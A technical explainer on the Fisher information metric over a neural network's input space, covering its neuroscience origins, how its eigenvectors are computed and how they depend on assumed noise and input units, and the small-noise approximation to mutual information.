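# The Fisher Information Metric on a Neural Network's Input Space: What Its Eigenvectors Show and Where the Small-Noise Approximation Fails

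## How Fisher information measures whether nearby inputs can be told apart

Fisher information measures how precisely an observer can estimate an unknown quantity from noisy data. Neuroscientists use it to study the senses, where the unknown quantity is a stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge, and the data are the responses of neurons. When the stimulus has many components, such as the pixels of an image, Fisher information is a matrix. This matrix defines a local distance between inputs, called the Fisher information metric. Two inputs are far apart under this metric if the responses make them easy to distinguish.

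Researchers can compute the same matrix for an artificial neural network, with an image or text as the input and the activity of the network's units as the response. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the small input changes to which the response is most sensitive, and some researchers interpret them as the features the network represents. Whether that interpretation is sound depends on what the matrix measures.

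### One noisy neuron

A single neuron in the visual cortex responds to an input x, the orientation of an edge. The neuron's tuning curve f(x) is its average response to x. On any one occasion the response r differs from this average because neurons are noisy. The simplest model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so each input produces a bell curve of possible responses, p(r|x), centred at f(x). A nearby input x + δ produces another bell curve centred at f(x + δ). Where the two curves overlap, an observer who sees the response cannot be sure which input caused it.

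Suppose the tuning curve has slope 2 near x and σ = 0.5. A step of 0.25 in the input moves the average response by 0.5, or one standard deviation of the noise. The two bell curves share about 62% of their area, and an observer who sees one response and picks the input that makes it more probable is right about 69% of the time. A step of 1 moves the average by four standard deviations, and the same observer is right about 98% of the time.

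How well a neuron distinguishes nearby inputs depends on the slope of its tuning curve, and a strong response doesn't imply a steep slope. At the peak of a bell-shaped tuning curve the slope is zero, so a very small step barely changes the average response. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated that when noise is low, a typical model neuron best encodes orientations 37 degrees to either side of the peak, close to where the curve is steepest.

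### From the likelihood to the Fisher matrix

The likelihood is p(r|x) regarded as a function of x, with the observed response r held fixed. The score is the derivative of its logarithm with respect to x: the rate at which the observed response becomes more or less probable as the input moves. For the Gaussian neuron the score is (r − f(x)) f′(x)/σ². Its average over responses to x is zero, since responses fall above and below f(x) equally often. Fisher information is the average of its square:

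F(x) = E[(∂ log p(r|x)/∂x)²] = f′(x)²/σ²

With slope 2 and σ = 0.5, this gives F = 4/0.25 = 16. The square root is 4, which means the average response moves by 4 noise standard deviations per unit of input.

The same F can come from very different neurons. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2022), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, give the example of sensitivity that is inversely proportional to the strength of the stimulus, a pattern common in human perception. This pattern arises when the average response grows as the logarithm of the stimulus and the noise is constant, but also when the average response grows linearly and the noise grows in proportion. Measuring F therefore reveals only the combined effect of the tuning curve and the noise.

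For an input with several components, the score ∇ log p(r|x) is a vector with one entry per component, and F(x) is the matrix E[∇ log p(r|x) ∇ log p(r|x)ᵀ]. If the noise in different neurons is independent, F(x) is the sum of the individual neurons' matrices.

The matrix earns its interpretation through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the inputs x and x + δ it is the average of log p(r|x) − log p(r|x + δ) over responses to x, or in words, the average evidence that one response supplies for the true input against its neighbour. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For small δ it has a simple form, and Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling back information geometry*, set out the proof. It begins by expanding the log-likelihood around x:

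log p(r|x + δ) ≈ log p(r|x) + δᵀ∇ log p(r|x) + ½ δᵀH δ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(r|x). Subtracting this from log p(r|x) cancels the leading term. The linear term vanishes on averaging, because the average score is ∫∇p dr = ∇∫p dr, and the integral of a probability density is always 1, whose gradient is zero. That leaves −½ δᵀE[H]δ. Writing out the second derivatives gives H = ∇²p/p − ∇ log p ∇ log pᵀ. The part ∇²p/p averages to zero by the same argument, so E[H] = −F(x), and therefore

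KL(p(r|x), p(r|x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

In the running example, a step of 0.25 gives a KL divergence of ½ × 16 × 0.25² = 0.5 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). KL divergence generally depends on the order of the two distributions, but Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, points out that both orders have the same second derivative where the distributions coincide, so the asymmetry disappears at small distances.

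For a straight tuning curve with constant Gaussian noise, the formula is exact at every distance. For a curved one, it holds only while the slope stays roughly constant. At the peak of the tuning curve, F is zero, so the formula predicts that no step is detectable, even though a large enough step lowers the response. The proof also requires every input to have the same range of possible responses. If the noise has hard limits, x can produce some responses that x + δ cannot, and the divergence is infinite however small the step.

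### The Cramér-Rao bound and discrimination thresholds

Fisher information also limits how precisely any observer can estimate x from the responses. An estimator is a rule that turns a response into a guess about x, and it is unbiased if its guesses are right on average. The variance of an unbiased estimator is at least 1/F(x), which is called the Cramér-Rao bound. If F(x) = 16, no unbiased estimator can have a standard deviation below 0.25. When the input has several components, the bound is the inverse matrix F(x)⁻¹, and the variance of the estimate along any unit vector u is at least uᵀF(x)⁻¹u.

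Perception is often biased, and for a biased estimator the bound on variance becomes (1 + b′)²/F, where b′ is the rate at which the bias changes with x. A rule that ignores the response and always gives the same answer has b′ = −1, so the bound falls to zero. Such a rule has no variance, but it is useless. Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009), in *Is the Homunculus “Aware” of Sensory Adaptation?*, showed that F can still be used to predict human performance in discrimination, the task of saying which of two stimuli has the larger value. A bias that stretches the scale of the guesses increases the distance between the two average guesses and the minimum noise in the guesses by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. The smallest difference that an observer can detect at a fixed rate of success is therefore at least a constant divided by √F, whatever the bias. For 76% correct answers the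 constant is about 1, which gives 0.25 in the running example.

This is a lower bound, and real observers may stay well above it. In simulations by Seriès and colleagues, a decoder that did not adjust when the neurons adapted to a stimulus did not reach the bound. Some researchers nevertheless infer F from behaviour. People usually discriminate orientations better near vertical and horizontal, and *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* takes this as a sign of higher Fisher information there. This inference assumes that people come close to the bound, or at least miss it by the same factor at every orientation.

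### The ellipse of equally detectable changes

With more than one input component, detectability depends on direction. Consider an input of two pixels and two neurons, each with independent noise of σ = 0.5. One neuron responds to the total brightness and has slope 2 when both pixels brighten together. The other responds to the difference and has slope 0.5 when one pixel brightens while the other dims by the same amount. The Fisher matrix is then

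F = [8.5 7.5; 7.5 8.5]

The eigenvectors of F are easier to interpret than its entries. Brightening both pixels equally is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ = 16, and trading brightness between them is an eigenvector with λ = 1. All changes δ with δᵀFδ = 1 are equally detectable and form an ellipse around x. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors, and each half-axis has length 1/√λ. Brightening both pixels equally therefore reaches the threshold at a length of 0.25, while trading brightness between them requires a length of 1. The largest eigenvalue gives the shortest axis because a smaller change is enough to reach the threshold in a more sensitive direction.

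In 1942 David MacAdam measured how far a colour must shift before an observer notices, and found that the thresholds around each colour form an ellipse whose size and tilt depend on the colour. Menke (2026), in *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information*, derived such ellipses from the Fisher information of three model populations of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Menke fitted the model jointly to MacAdam's data and three other sets of thresholds, 96 conditions in all. Its scores on STRESS, a measure of misfit where 0 is perfect agreement, ranged from 20.8 to 30.8 across the four sets. Because the model's 17 free parameters were fitted to the same data used to score it, the result shows that a Fisher metric can fit human thresholds, but not that it can predict them in advance.

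The axes also depend on the units used to measure the input. If the second pixel is recorded in units a tenth the size, its brightness values become ten times larger. The same physical changes remain equally detectable, but the leading eigenvector now points almost entirely along the first pixel. An eigenvector is called the most sensitive direction based on a comparison of changes of equal length, and this length must be defined separately from F. For images, it is usually the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

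### Why this metric and not another

A Riemannian metric defines the length of small steps from each point in a space, and it varies smoothly from point to point. F(x) gives a small step δ the length √(δᵀF(x)δ), and adding up these lengths along a path gives the path's total length. For the neuron with slope 2 and σ = 0.5, if the tuning curve stays straight, the path from x = 0 to x = 10 has length 40, meaning that the mean response changes by 40 noise standard deviations. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) recounts that C. R. Rao proposed both the Cramér-Rao bound and the Fisher information metric in one 1945 paper.

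Strictly, a Riemannian metric must give every nonzero step a positive length. The Fisher information of a single neuron that responds to two pixels doesn't meet this requirement, because some combination of changes to the pixels leaves the neuron's average response unchanged. Any system with fewer response dimensions than input dimensions has input directions like this, so F has at least one eigenvalue of zero.

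Probability distributions can be compared in many other ways, and the usual justification for choosing F is a theorem by the Russian mathematician Nikolai Čencov (also spelled Chentsov). The theorem uses sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep everything relevant to the unknown quantity. If ten identical neurons respond to x with independent Gaussian noise of constant size, their average response is sufficient, so a reasonable distance between inputs should not change when the average replaces the ten values. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) states the original result that, among metrics defined on all statistical models with finitely many possible data values, the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under every sufficient statistic. *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices* gives an equivalent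 version, in which the Fisher metric is the only one under which adding further noise to the data never increases distances.

Later proofs cover continuous data under various extra assumptions, and Dowty adds one for exponential families, a large class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for neural responses: the range of possible responses must not depend on the input, p(r|x) must be differentiable in x, and F must be finite. It also makes explicit that the metric at x may depend only on p(r|x) and its first derivatives there, so F is local by assumption. The theorem singles out one metric for a given response distribution, but it does not determine that distribution. A deterministic network produces the same activity every time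 it receives the same input, so someone has to choose the noise before the theorem can apply.

### Inputs and parameters

In most of the machine-learning literature, "Fisher information" refers to a different matrix, built from derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, the weights that training adjusts. It measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights change. Grosse lists its uses, including natural gradient descent, which rescales each training update according to its effect on the predicted distribution. Input-space Fisher information measures how much the predictions change when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. For a network with a million weights that reads images of 784 pixels, the parameter matrix has a million rows and the input matrix has 784. The algebra is the same, but results about one matrix don't directly apply to the other.

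### Sensitivity, information and effect

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an input with a finite number of possible values, it is H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits, so eight equally likely orientations have 3 bits of entropy. If a response rules out all but two of them and leaves those equally likely, 1 bit remains and the response has supplied 2 bits. Mutual information is the average of this reduction over all inputs and responses: I(r; x) = H(x) − H(x|r), where H(x|r) is the average entropy that remains after seeing r. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum, and the difference is still the average reduction in uncertainty. Mutual information depends on how often each input occurs, as *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) stresses, while F(x) does not.

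The neuron with F = 16 can resolve steps of about 0.25. If its inputs typically vary by 10, its response narrows them down a great deal. If they vary by only 0.01, its response gives almost no information about them, although F is 16 in both cases. Fisher information also doesn't measure whether distant inputs can be confused. Azeglio and colleagues compare two tuning curves that are equally steep at every point, one that rises and then falls and one that rises throughout. The two curves have the same Fisher information, but only the one that keeps rising lets an observer tell the left half of the input range from the right. Fisher information does approximate mutual information when the noise is small enough, under conditions that rule out such confusions.

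Whether an input direction is encoded is therefore a separate question from whether it affects the network's outputs. A direction is encoded if seeing the response reduces uncertainty along it, given how inputs actually vary. It affects outputs if changes of the size found in real data alter them. For example, in a network that names the animal in a photograph, a middle layer may carry precise information about the colour of the wall behind the animal that the final layer doesn't use. Wall colour is then encoded in the middle layer but has no effect on the answer. A large eigenvalue of F for the middle layer doesn't establish either property. It shows only that a very small change along the corresponding direction would be detectable if it occurred.

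## Computing the metric and its eigenvectors for a trained network

To compute F for a deterministic network, researchers use one of two response distributions. The first comes from adding assumed noise to a hidden layer's activations, and it gives the representation Fisher metric. The second consists of the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes, and it gives the output Fisher metric. The two matrices can have quite different eigenvectors, even for the same network and input.

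### A hidden layer with assumed noise

Let f(x) be the vector of activations in a hidden layer. The usual assumption is that the response r equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the noise variances of the individual units, and the other entries describe how the noise in one unit varies with the noise in another. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

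log p(r|x) = −½ (r − f(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − f(x))

The Jacobian D(x) holds the derivatives of the activations, with one row per unit and one column per input component. By the chain rule the score is DᵀΣ⁻¹(r − f), so

F(x) = DᵀΣ⁻¹ E[(r − f)(r − f)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹D = DᵀΣ⁻¹D

because the expectation in the middle is Σ itself, which cancels one of the two inverses. With one unit and one input this is f′(x)²/σ², the formula for the noisy neuron. Geometers call such a matrix a pullback metric: D carries a small input step into the layer, and Σ⁻¹ measures its length there in units of the noise. If Σ changed with x, F would have a second term, since the size of the noise would then also carry information about the input.

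When every unit has independent noise of the same size, Σ = σ²I and F = DᵀD/σ². *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) uses this form with σ = 1. Changing σ scales every eigenvalue by the same factor and does not change the eigenvectors. The absolute size of the eigenvalues therefore has no meaning in a deterministic network. As σ goes to zero, the eigenvalues and the mutual information grow without limit.

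A layer with two inputs and two units is small enough to work by hand. The units use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

r₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂), r₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

At x = (1, 1) both units are active, and with σ = 1

D = [2 2; 2 −1], F = DᵀD = [8 2; 2 5]

Multiplying F by (2, 1) gives (18, 9), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (−1, 2) gives (−4, 8), so the other eigenvalue is 4. The most detectable small change raises x₁ twice as much as x₂. At x = (1, 3) the second unit receives −1 and stays at zero, so its row of D is zero and F becomes [4 4; 4 4]. The eigenvalues are now 8 and 0, and a small step that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount does not change the layer's output.

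### The output probabilities of a classifier

A classifier with C classes computes a raw score z_c for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c)/Σₖ exp(zₖ). The response is now the class label y, which takes the value c with probability p_c, so the expectation in the definition of F is a finite sum:

F(x) = Σ_c p_c g_c g_cᵀ, where g_c = ∇ₓ log p_c = ∇z_c − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

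Each g_c is one class's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients over all classes. F is therefore the covariance of the logit gradients under p, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) write it in *FRInGe* as Dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)D, where D is the Jacobian of the logits. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces the Σ⁻¹ in the hidden-layer formula and is computed from the network's output probabilities, with no assumption about noise.

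Most eigenvalues of this matrix are zero. Grementieri and Fioresi (2022) prove in *Model-Centric Data Manifold* that its rank is at most C − 1. Since p_c∇log p_c = ∇p_c, the weighted sum Σ_c p_c g_c is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The C vectors g_c are therefore linearly dependent and span at most C − 1 dimensions. For a classifier that sorts images of 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 classes, the matrix has at least 149,529 zero eigenvalues at every image.

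With two classes only one eigenvalue can be nonzero. Let s = z₁ − z₂ be the logit difference. Then g₁ = p₂∇s and g₂ = −p₁∇s, and as Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, show, the sum collapses to

F(x) = p₁p₂² ∇s∇sᵀ + p₂p₁² ∇s∇sᵀ = p₁p₂ ∇s∇sᵀ

For two classes, the top eigenvector is parallel to the ordinary gradient ∇s, so the Fisher matrix gives no direction beyond the one found by a single gradient calculation.

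Suppose the two ReLU units above are the logits of a two-class classifier. At x = (1, 1) the logits are 4 and 1, so s = 3 and p₁ is about 0.95. Here ∇s = (2, 2) − (2, −1) = (0, 3), and F has a single nonzero eigenvalue of about 0.41, along x₂. Raising x₁ increases both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the representation metric of the same two units, a unit step along x₁ has squared length 8, close to the maximum of 9.

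The factor p₁p₂ makes F smaller when predictions are confident. It is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely and about 0.0001 when one has a probability of 99.99%, so the same logit gradient gives an eigenvalue 2,500 times smaller. F can therefore be small even where the logits are steep, although Zhang and colleagues interpret a small F as a sign of a stable region. Suppose s = 10 and the logit difference falls by 20 for each unit moved in some direction. F along that direction is 0.018, and the quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.002 nats for a step of 0.5. That step makes the two classes equally likely, so the true divergence is 0.69 nats, about 300 times as large.

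With more classes, the largest eigenvalue of F is at most 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Zhang and colleagues leave out the 2 in their main theorem, although their list of norms for network components includes it. The 2 is necessary because if two equally likely classes have logit gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), F has an eigenvalue of 1, but without the 2 the bound would be 0.5.

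Training makes predictions confident, so it also shrinks F. Grementieri and Fioresi trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and found that by the end of training the trace of F (the sum of its eigenvalues), averaged over 1,000 fixed images, was almost zero. In *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, Tron and Fioresi (2024) studied a similar network with 98% accuracy and found much smaller eigenvalues on MNIST digits than on images of random noise, a pattern that emerged only with training. Ranking inputs by their largest eigenvalue therefore partly ranks them by how unsure the network is.

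In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) studied a version of F built from the true class probabilities instead of a network's estimates. They found that its maxima generally lie near the boundary between two classes but not on it. The factor p₁p₂ is largest on the boundary, but F also depends on |∇s|², so if the logit difference is still steepening there, the product peaks slightly to the steeper side. They also showed analytically that, in a wide network with weak noise, maximising the information that a hidden layer carries about the class makes the layer's Fisher matrix follow the one built from the true class probabilities. In their simulations with MNIST, the two matched after training.

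### Finding eigenvectors without building the matrix

For an image of 150,528 values, F has about 23 billion entries and would fill about 90 gigabytes. The standard algorithms avoid storing F because they use only its product with a vector v. For a hidden layer this product is DᵀΣ⁻¹(Dv), and automatic differentiation computes it without forming D. A forward pass gives the Jacobian-vector product Dv, the rate at which the activations change along v. This is multiplied by Σ⁻¹, and then a backward pass like the one used in training applies Dᵀ. Martino and Tschiatschek handle the output metric the same way, with diag(p) − ppᵀ in place of Σ⁻¹.

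Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by F, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector turns toward the leading eigenvector, and the factor by which F stretches it converges to the largest eigenvalue. With F = [8 2; 2 5] and a start at (1, 0), the first three estimates of the eigenvalue are 8.25, 8.83 and 8.97, approaching 9. The ratio of the vector's second component to its first is 0.25, 0.38 and 0.45 after these steps, approaching 0.5. Each step multiplies the error in direction by roughly the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, here 4/9.

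To find the smallest eigenvalue, Berardino and colleagues run the same iteration on F − λ_max I. The shift makes the largest eigenvalue zero and moves the smallest furthest from zero. In the example, the shifted matrix is [−1 2; 2 −4], which maps (1, 0) to the correct eigenvector, (−1, 2), in one step. The corresponding eigenvalue of the shifted matrix is −5, and adding back λ_max = 9 gives 4, the smallest eigenvalue of F.

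This method works less well in more than two dimensions. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the two smallest are 1 and 0.5, the shifted values are −99 and −99.5, and the iteration needs about 900 steps to increase the component along the last eigenvector by a factor of 100 relative to the one before it. If many eigenvalues are exactly zero, the iteration settles on whichever null direction is closest to its random start, so the "least noticeable" change it returns is an arbitrary choice among many. This must happen at the deepest layer that Berardino and colleagues analysed in VGG16, an image-recognition network, because that layer has fewer units than the image has pixels.

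When a classifier has few classes, all the nonzero eigenvalues of F can be computed at once from a small matrix. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the vectors √p_c g_c, so that F = GGᵀ. The Gram matrix K = GᵀG has only C rows. If Kv = λv, where λ > 0 and v has length 1, then F(Gv) = G(GᵀGv) = λGv, so Gv is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue, and dividing it by √λ gives it length 1. Sengupta and Anastasio apply the method to retinal scans of 256 × 256 pixels, which they classify into three classes, so K is 3 × 3 while F has 65,536 rows. Most of the computation goes into the gradients, one per class. With thousands of classes, power iteration often takes less computation if only the top eigenvector matters. The same identity works for a narrow hidden layer, where DDᵀ has the nonzero eigenvalues of DᵀD.

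Zhang and colleagues also estimate the largest eigenvalue as the largest value of vᵀFv/vᵀv over a set of random vectors v. With many thousands of input dimensions, a random vector almost never points near the top eigenvector, so they apply this method to the C × C matrix instead.

Researchers often find a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest, whichever algorithm they use. That alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) analysed wide networks with random weights. They used a matrix that measures how the outputs respond to changes in the input and hidden activations, averaged over inputs, and found that a few of its eigenvalues were already far larger than the rest.

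### How the assumed noise changes the eigenvectors

Researchers usually assume equal independent noise because it is simple, but other choices of Σ give other eigenvectors. With equal noise, the example layer has its top eigenvector at (2, 1). If the second unit has half the noise variance of the first, then Σ⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 2] and

F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D = [12 0; 0 6]

so the top eigenvector is now x₁ alone. Correlated noise can even reverse the order. With Σ = [5 3.5; 3.5 4.25], a correlation of 0.76 between the units, the result is F = [1 0; 0 4], and x₂ becomes the most detectable direction. Raising x₁ pushes both units up together, and this noise does the same, so it hides changes in x₁. Raising x₂ pushes the units in opposite directions, which the noise rarely does.

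If a layer has as many units as inputs and D is invertible, then for any positive-definite matrix M, the noise covariance Σ = DM⁻¹Dᵀ gives F = M at that input. Any direction can therefore be the top eigenvector for some choice of noise. However, no invertible Σ can change the null space of F, because a step v with Dv = 0 does not change any unit's activation to first order.

Equal noise isn't a neutral default either. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Doing this to the second unit of the example changes D to [2 2; 4 −2] and F to [20 −4; −4 8], which moves the top eigenvector from (1, 0.5) to about (1, −0.3). The output metric stays the same because the output probabilities do.

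### How the scale of the inputs changes the eigenvectors

Rescaling the inputs changes the eigenvectors too, as it did with the two pixels. Suppose that x₂ in the two-unit layer is a distance in kilometres. A mile is about 1.6 kilometres, so switching to miles multiplies the second column of D by 1.6 and, with equal noise, gives

F′ = [8 3.2; 3.2 12.8]

Measuring the second input in miles instead of kilometres changes the top eigenvector from (2, 1) to (1, 2), with eigenvalue 14.4. Converted back to kilometres, the new eigenvector is (1, 3.2), so it describes a different physical change to the input than (2, 1) did.

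If x = Ax′, then F′ = AᵀFA, and every physical step remains as detectable as before. The eigenvector equation Fv = λv, however, also depends on the Euclidean inner product, which in general only rotations and reflections preserve. *To Bin or Not To Bin* (2007), a cosmology paper that uses Fisher matrices, concludes in an appendix that their eigenvectors are formally "not well-defined" and depend on the basis in which one computes them.

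Even Euclidean pixel distance, the usual measure for images, depends on how brightness is recorded. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so equal steps in stored value don't correspond to equal steps in light intensity. Converting between stored values and light intensity rescales each pixel by an amount that depends on its brightness, which changes the eigenvectors.

One way out is to state the yardstick explicitly and take it from the data. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the generalised eigenproblem

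Fv = λC⁻¹v

finds the directions that maximise vᵀFv/vᵀC⁻¹v. Rescaling the inputs changes F and C⁻¹ in the same way, so the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors describe the same physical changes. With one input component, λ is simply F times the variance s². The neuron with F = 16 has λ = 1,600 if its inputs vary with a standard deviation of 10, and λ = 0.0016 if they vary with a standard deviation of 0.01.

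Suppose that in the example, with F = [8 2; 2 5], the inputs vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The top generalised eigenvector then lies almost exactly along x₂, with λ = 5.0, and the other has λ = 0.07. The ordinary eigenvector (2, 1) put most of its weight on x₁, which barely varies in this dataset. If the response is linear and the inputs are Gaussian, observing the response divides the variance along each generalised direction by 1 + λ, which removes five-sixths of the variance along the leading direction and about 7% along the other.

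The same ratio is standard in Bayesian inverse problems, which involve inferring many unknowns from few measurements, with the prior covariance in place of C. *Likelihood-informed Model Reduction for Bayesian Inference of Static Structural Loads* (2025) applies it to the loads on a structure, and *Dimension and model reduction approaches for linear Bayesian inverse problems* (2025) describes the leading directions as highly informed by the data relative to their prior uncertainty. For nonlinear models, F varies from point to point. *Likelihood-informed dimension reduction for nonlinear inverse problems* (2014) therefore solves the problem locally, then builds one linear subspace to capture most of the local directions. Measurement and prior have equal influence where λ = 1.

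One can also measure a network's sensitivity relative to that of a second network. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) uses the generalised eigenvectors of two models' Fisher matrices, which are the image changes on which the models' relative sensitivities differ most. The pixel units cancel here too, but these eigenvectors describe how the two models differ rather than either model alone.

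### The null space and the proposed data manifold

Nearly every direction is null in the output metric of an image classifier. Grementieri and Fioresi call the null directions noise directions and suggest that the remaining ones, at most C − 1 at each point, trace out a surface on which the data lie. This surface would be a data manifold, the thin part of input space near which real inputs fall, and one could find it from the classifier alone.

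A foliation divides a space into non-overlapping surfaces called leaves, much as a book divides into pages. A set of allowed directions at each point produces leaves only if it meets a condition. Moving a little along one allowed direction and then another ends at a slightly different place from making the same moves in reverse order, and the gap between the two end points must itself be an allowed direction. Grementieri and Fioresi proved that ReLU classifiers meet this condition wherever the rank of F is constant. While the same units stay active, the logits are linear functions of the input, so the allowed directions are the same at every point and the leaf is flat. Tron and Fioresi checked the condition numerically in ten-class networks. With ReLU units, the nine allowed directions and the gaps from pairs of them spanned 9 dimensions. With sigmoid units, which are smooth, they spanned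 45, the maximum for nine directions and 36 gaps, so these networks have no such leaves.

The evidence that real data share one leaf comes from experiments on MNIST. Because F nearly vanishes in a fully trained network, Grementieri and Fioresi used a partly trained one. Starting from one test image, they moved towards another in steps of length 0.1, keeping only the part of each step that lay in directions where F is nonzero. In the examples they show, the paths reached their targets within 5,000 steps, and some paths also reached mirrored digits that resemble letters. Starting from an image with added noise, the same procedure had not reached a clean digit after 10,000 steps. When they moved along null directions instead, the image turned into noise while the classifier still assigned high confidence to the original digit.

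The last of these results depends very little on the network. The researchers took a fixed random direction and removed its part in the nonzero subspace at every step. In a space of 784 dimensions, removing nine reduces a random vector's squared length by about 1% on average, so what remains looks like noise for almost any classifier. The null space also contains changes that no one would call noise, such as any change in the slant or thickness of the strokes that doesn't affect the class probabilities. The dimension of the leaves, and therefore of the null space, depends on the classification task, as Grementieri and Fioresi acknowledge. A network trained to sort the same digits into only two classes would have leaves of at most one dimension. Their paths between the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 were hard to interpret and looked much like simple blends of the two images.

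Tron and Fioresi describe the link between the foliation and dimensionality reduction as still a conjecture. Later theory has made it harder to claim that the data lie on a single leaf. The allowed directions can jump where a ReLU unit switches on or off, and Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* that, for generic weights, these directions do not vary smoothly across the whole input space. To recover a foliation, they set the allowed directions to zero on a finite set of hyperplanes that contains the points where smoothness fails. This set has zero volume, but no leaf can cross it, so two digits on opposite sides of such a hyperplane lie on different leaves of the resulting foliation. The paths in the MNIST experiments could cross these hyperplanes only because their steps had a finite length, and at each crossing a finite step can also drift off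 the leaf where it began.

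## How Fisher information approximates mutual information when noise is small

When each response confines the input to one small neighbourhood, a formula links mutual information to F(x):

I(r; x) ≈ h(x) + ½ E[log det F(x)] − (d/2) log 2πe

Here d is the number of input components, E is the average over inputs, and det F is the product of the eigenvalues of F. The first term, h(x) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, is the entropy of a continuous input. Unlike the entropy of a discrete input, it can be negative. For example, if x is uniformly distributed over an interval of width w, then h(x) = log w, which is negative when w < 1.

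### From a narrow posterior to the formula

Mutual information is h(x) − h(x|r), so the main task is to find h(x|r), the uncertainty about the input x that remains after observing the response r. By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(x|r), the probability of each input given the response, is proportional to p(r|x) p(x).

Suppose that N neurons respond with independent noise. The log-likelihood is then a sum of N terms, one for each neuron. Let x̂ be the input at which this sum peaks. The slope there is zero, so near x̂

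log p(r|x) ≈ log p(r|x̂) + ½ (x − x̂)ᵀH (x − x̂)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. H differs from one response to the next, but it is a sum over many neurons, so its fluctuations are small compared with its average, −F. F grows in proportion to N while the prior p(x) stays the same. With enough neurons the likelihood outweighs the prior, and

p(x|r) ∝ exp(−½ (x − x̂)ᵀF(x̂)(x − x̂))

This is a Gaussian centred at x̂ with covariance F⁻¹. A few neurons with weak Gaussian noise give the same result, because F is then proportional to 1/σ².

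The entropy of a d-dimensional Gaussian is (d/2) log 2πe plus half the log determinant of its covariance. For a covariance of F⁻¹, that comes to (d/2) log 2πe − ½ log det F(x̂). Since x̂ lies close to the true input, averaging over responses is nearly the same as averaging over inputs, and

h(x|r) ≈ (d/2) log 2πe − ½ E[log det F(x)]

Subtracting this from h(x) gives the formula.

The result came to neuroscience from statistics. *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding* (Huang and Zhang, 2016) traces it to Clarke and Barron, who derived a formula of this kind in 1990 for estimating a parameter from repeated independent observations. Rissanen generalised it in 1996 to choosing between statistical models. *Mutual information, Fisher information, and population coding* (Brunel and Nadal, 1998) applied it to large populations of neurons and proved it for one-dimensional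 inputs.

The formula does not depend on the units of the input, although the eigenvectors of F do. If a new unit makes every value of x ten times larger, h(x) rises by log 10 for each component, and ½ log det F falls by the same amount. Doubling any one eigenvalue of F at every input adds half a bit, so the formula does not weight the leading eigenvectors more than the others. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance C and F is the same everywhere, the formula reduces to ½ Σ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the generalised problem Fv = λC⁻¹v.

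### A neuron with a straight tuning curve

Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and one neuron has the tuning curve f(x) = x and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05. Then h(x) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and F = 1/0.05² = 400 at every input, so ½ log₂ F = 4.32 bits. The constant ½ log₂ 2πe is 2.05 bits. The formula gives

I(r; x) ≈ 1 + 4.32 − 2.05 = 3.27 bits

An observer would gain about as much by learning, without error, which of ten equal segments of the range contains x.

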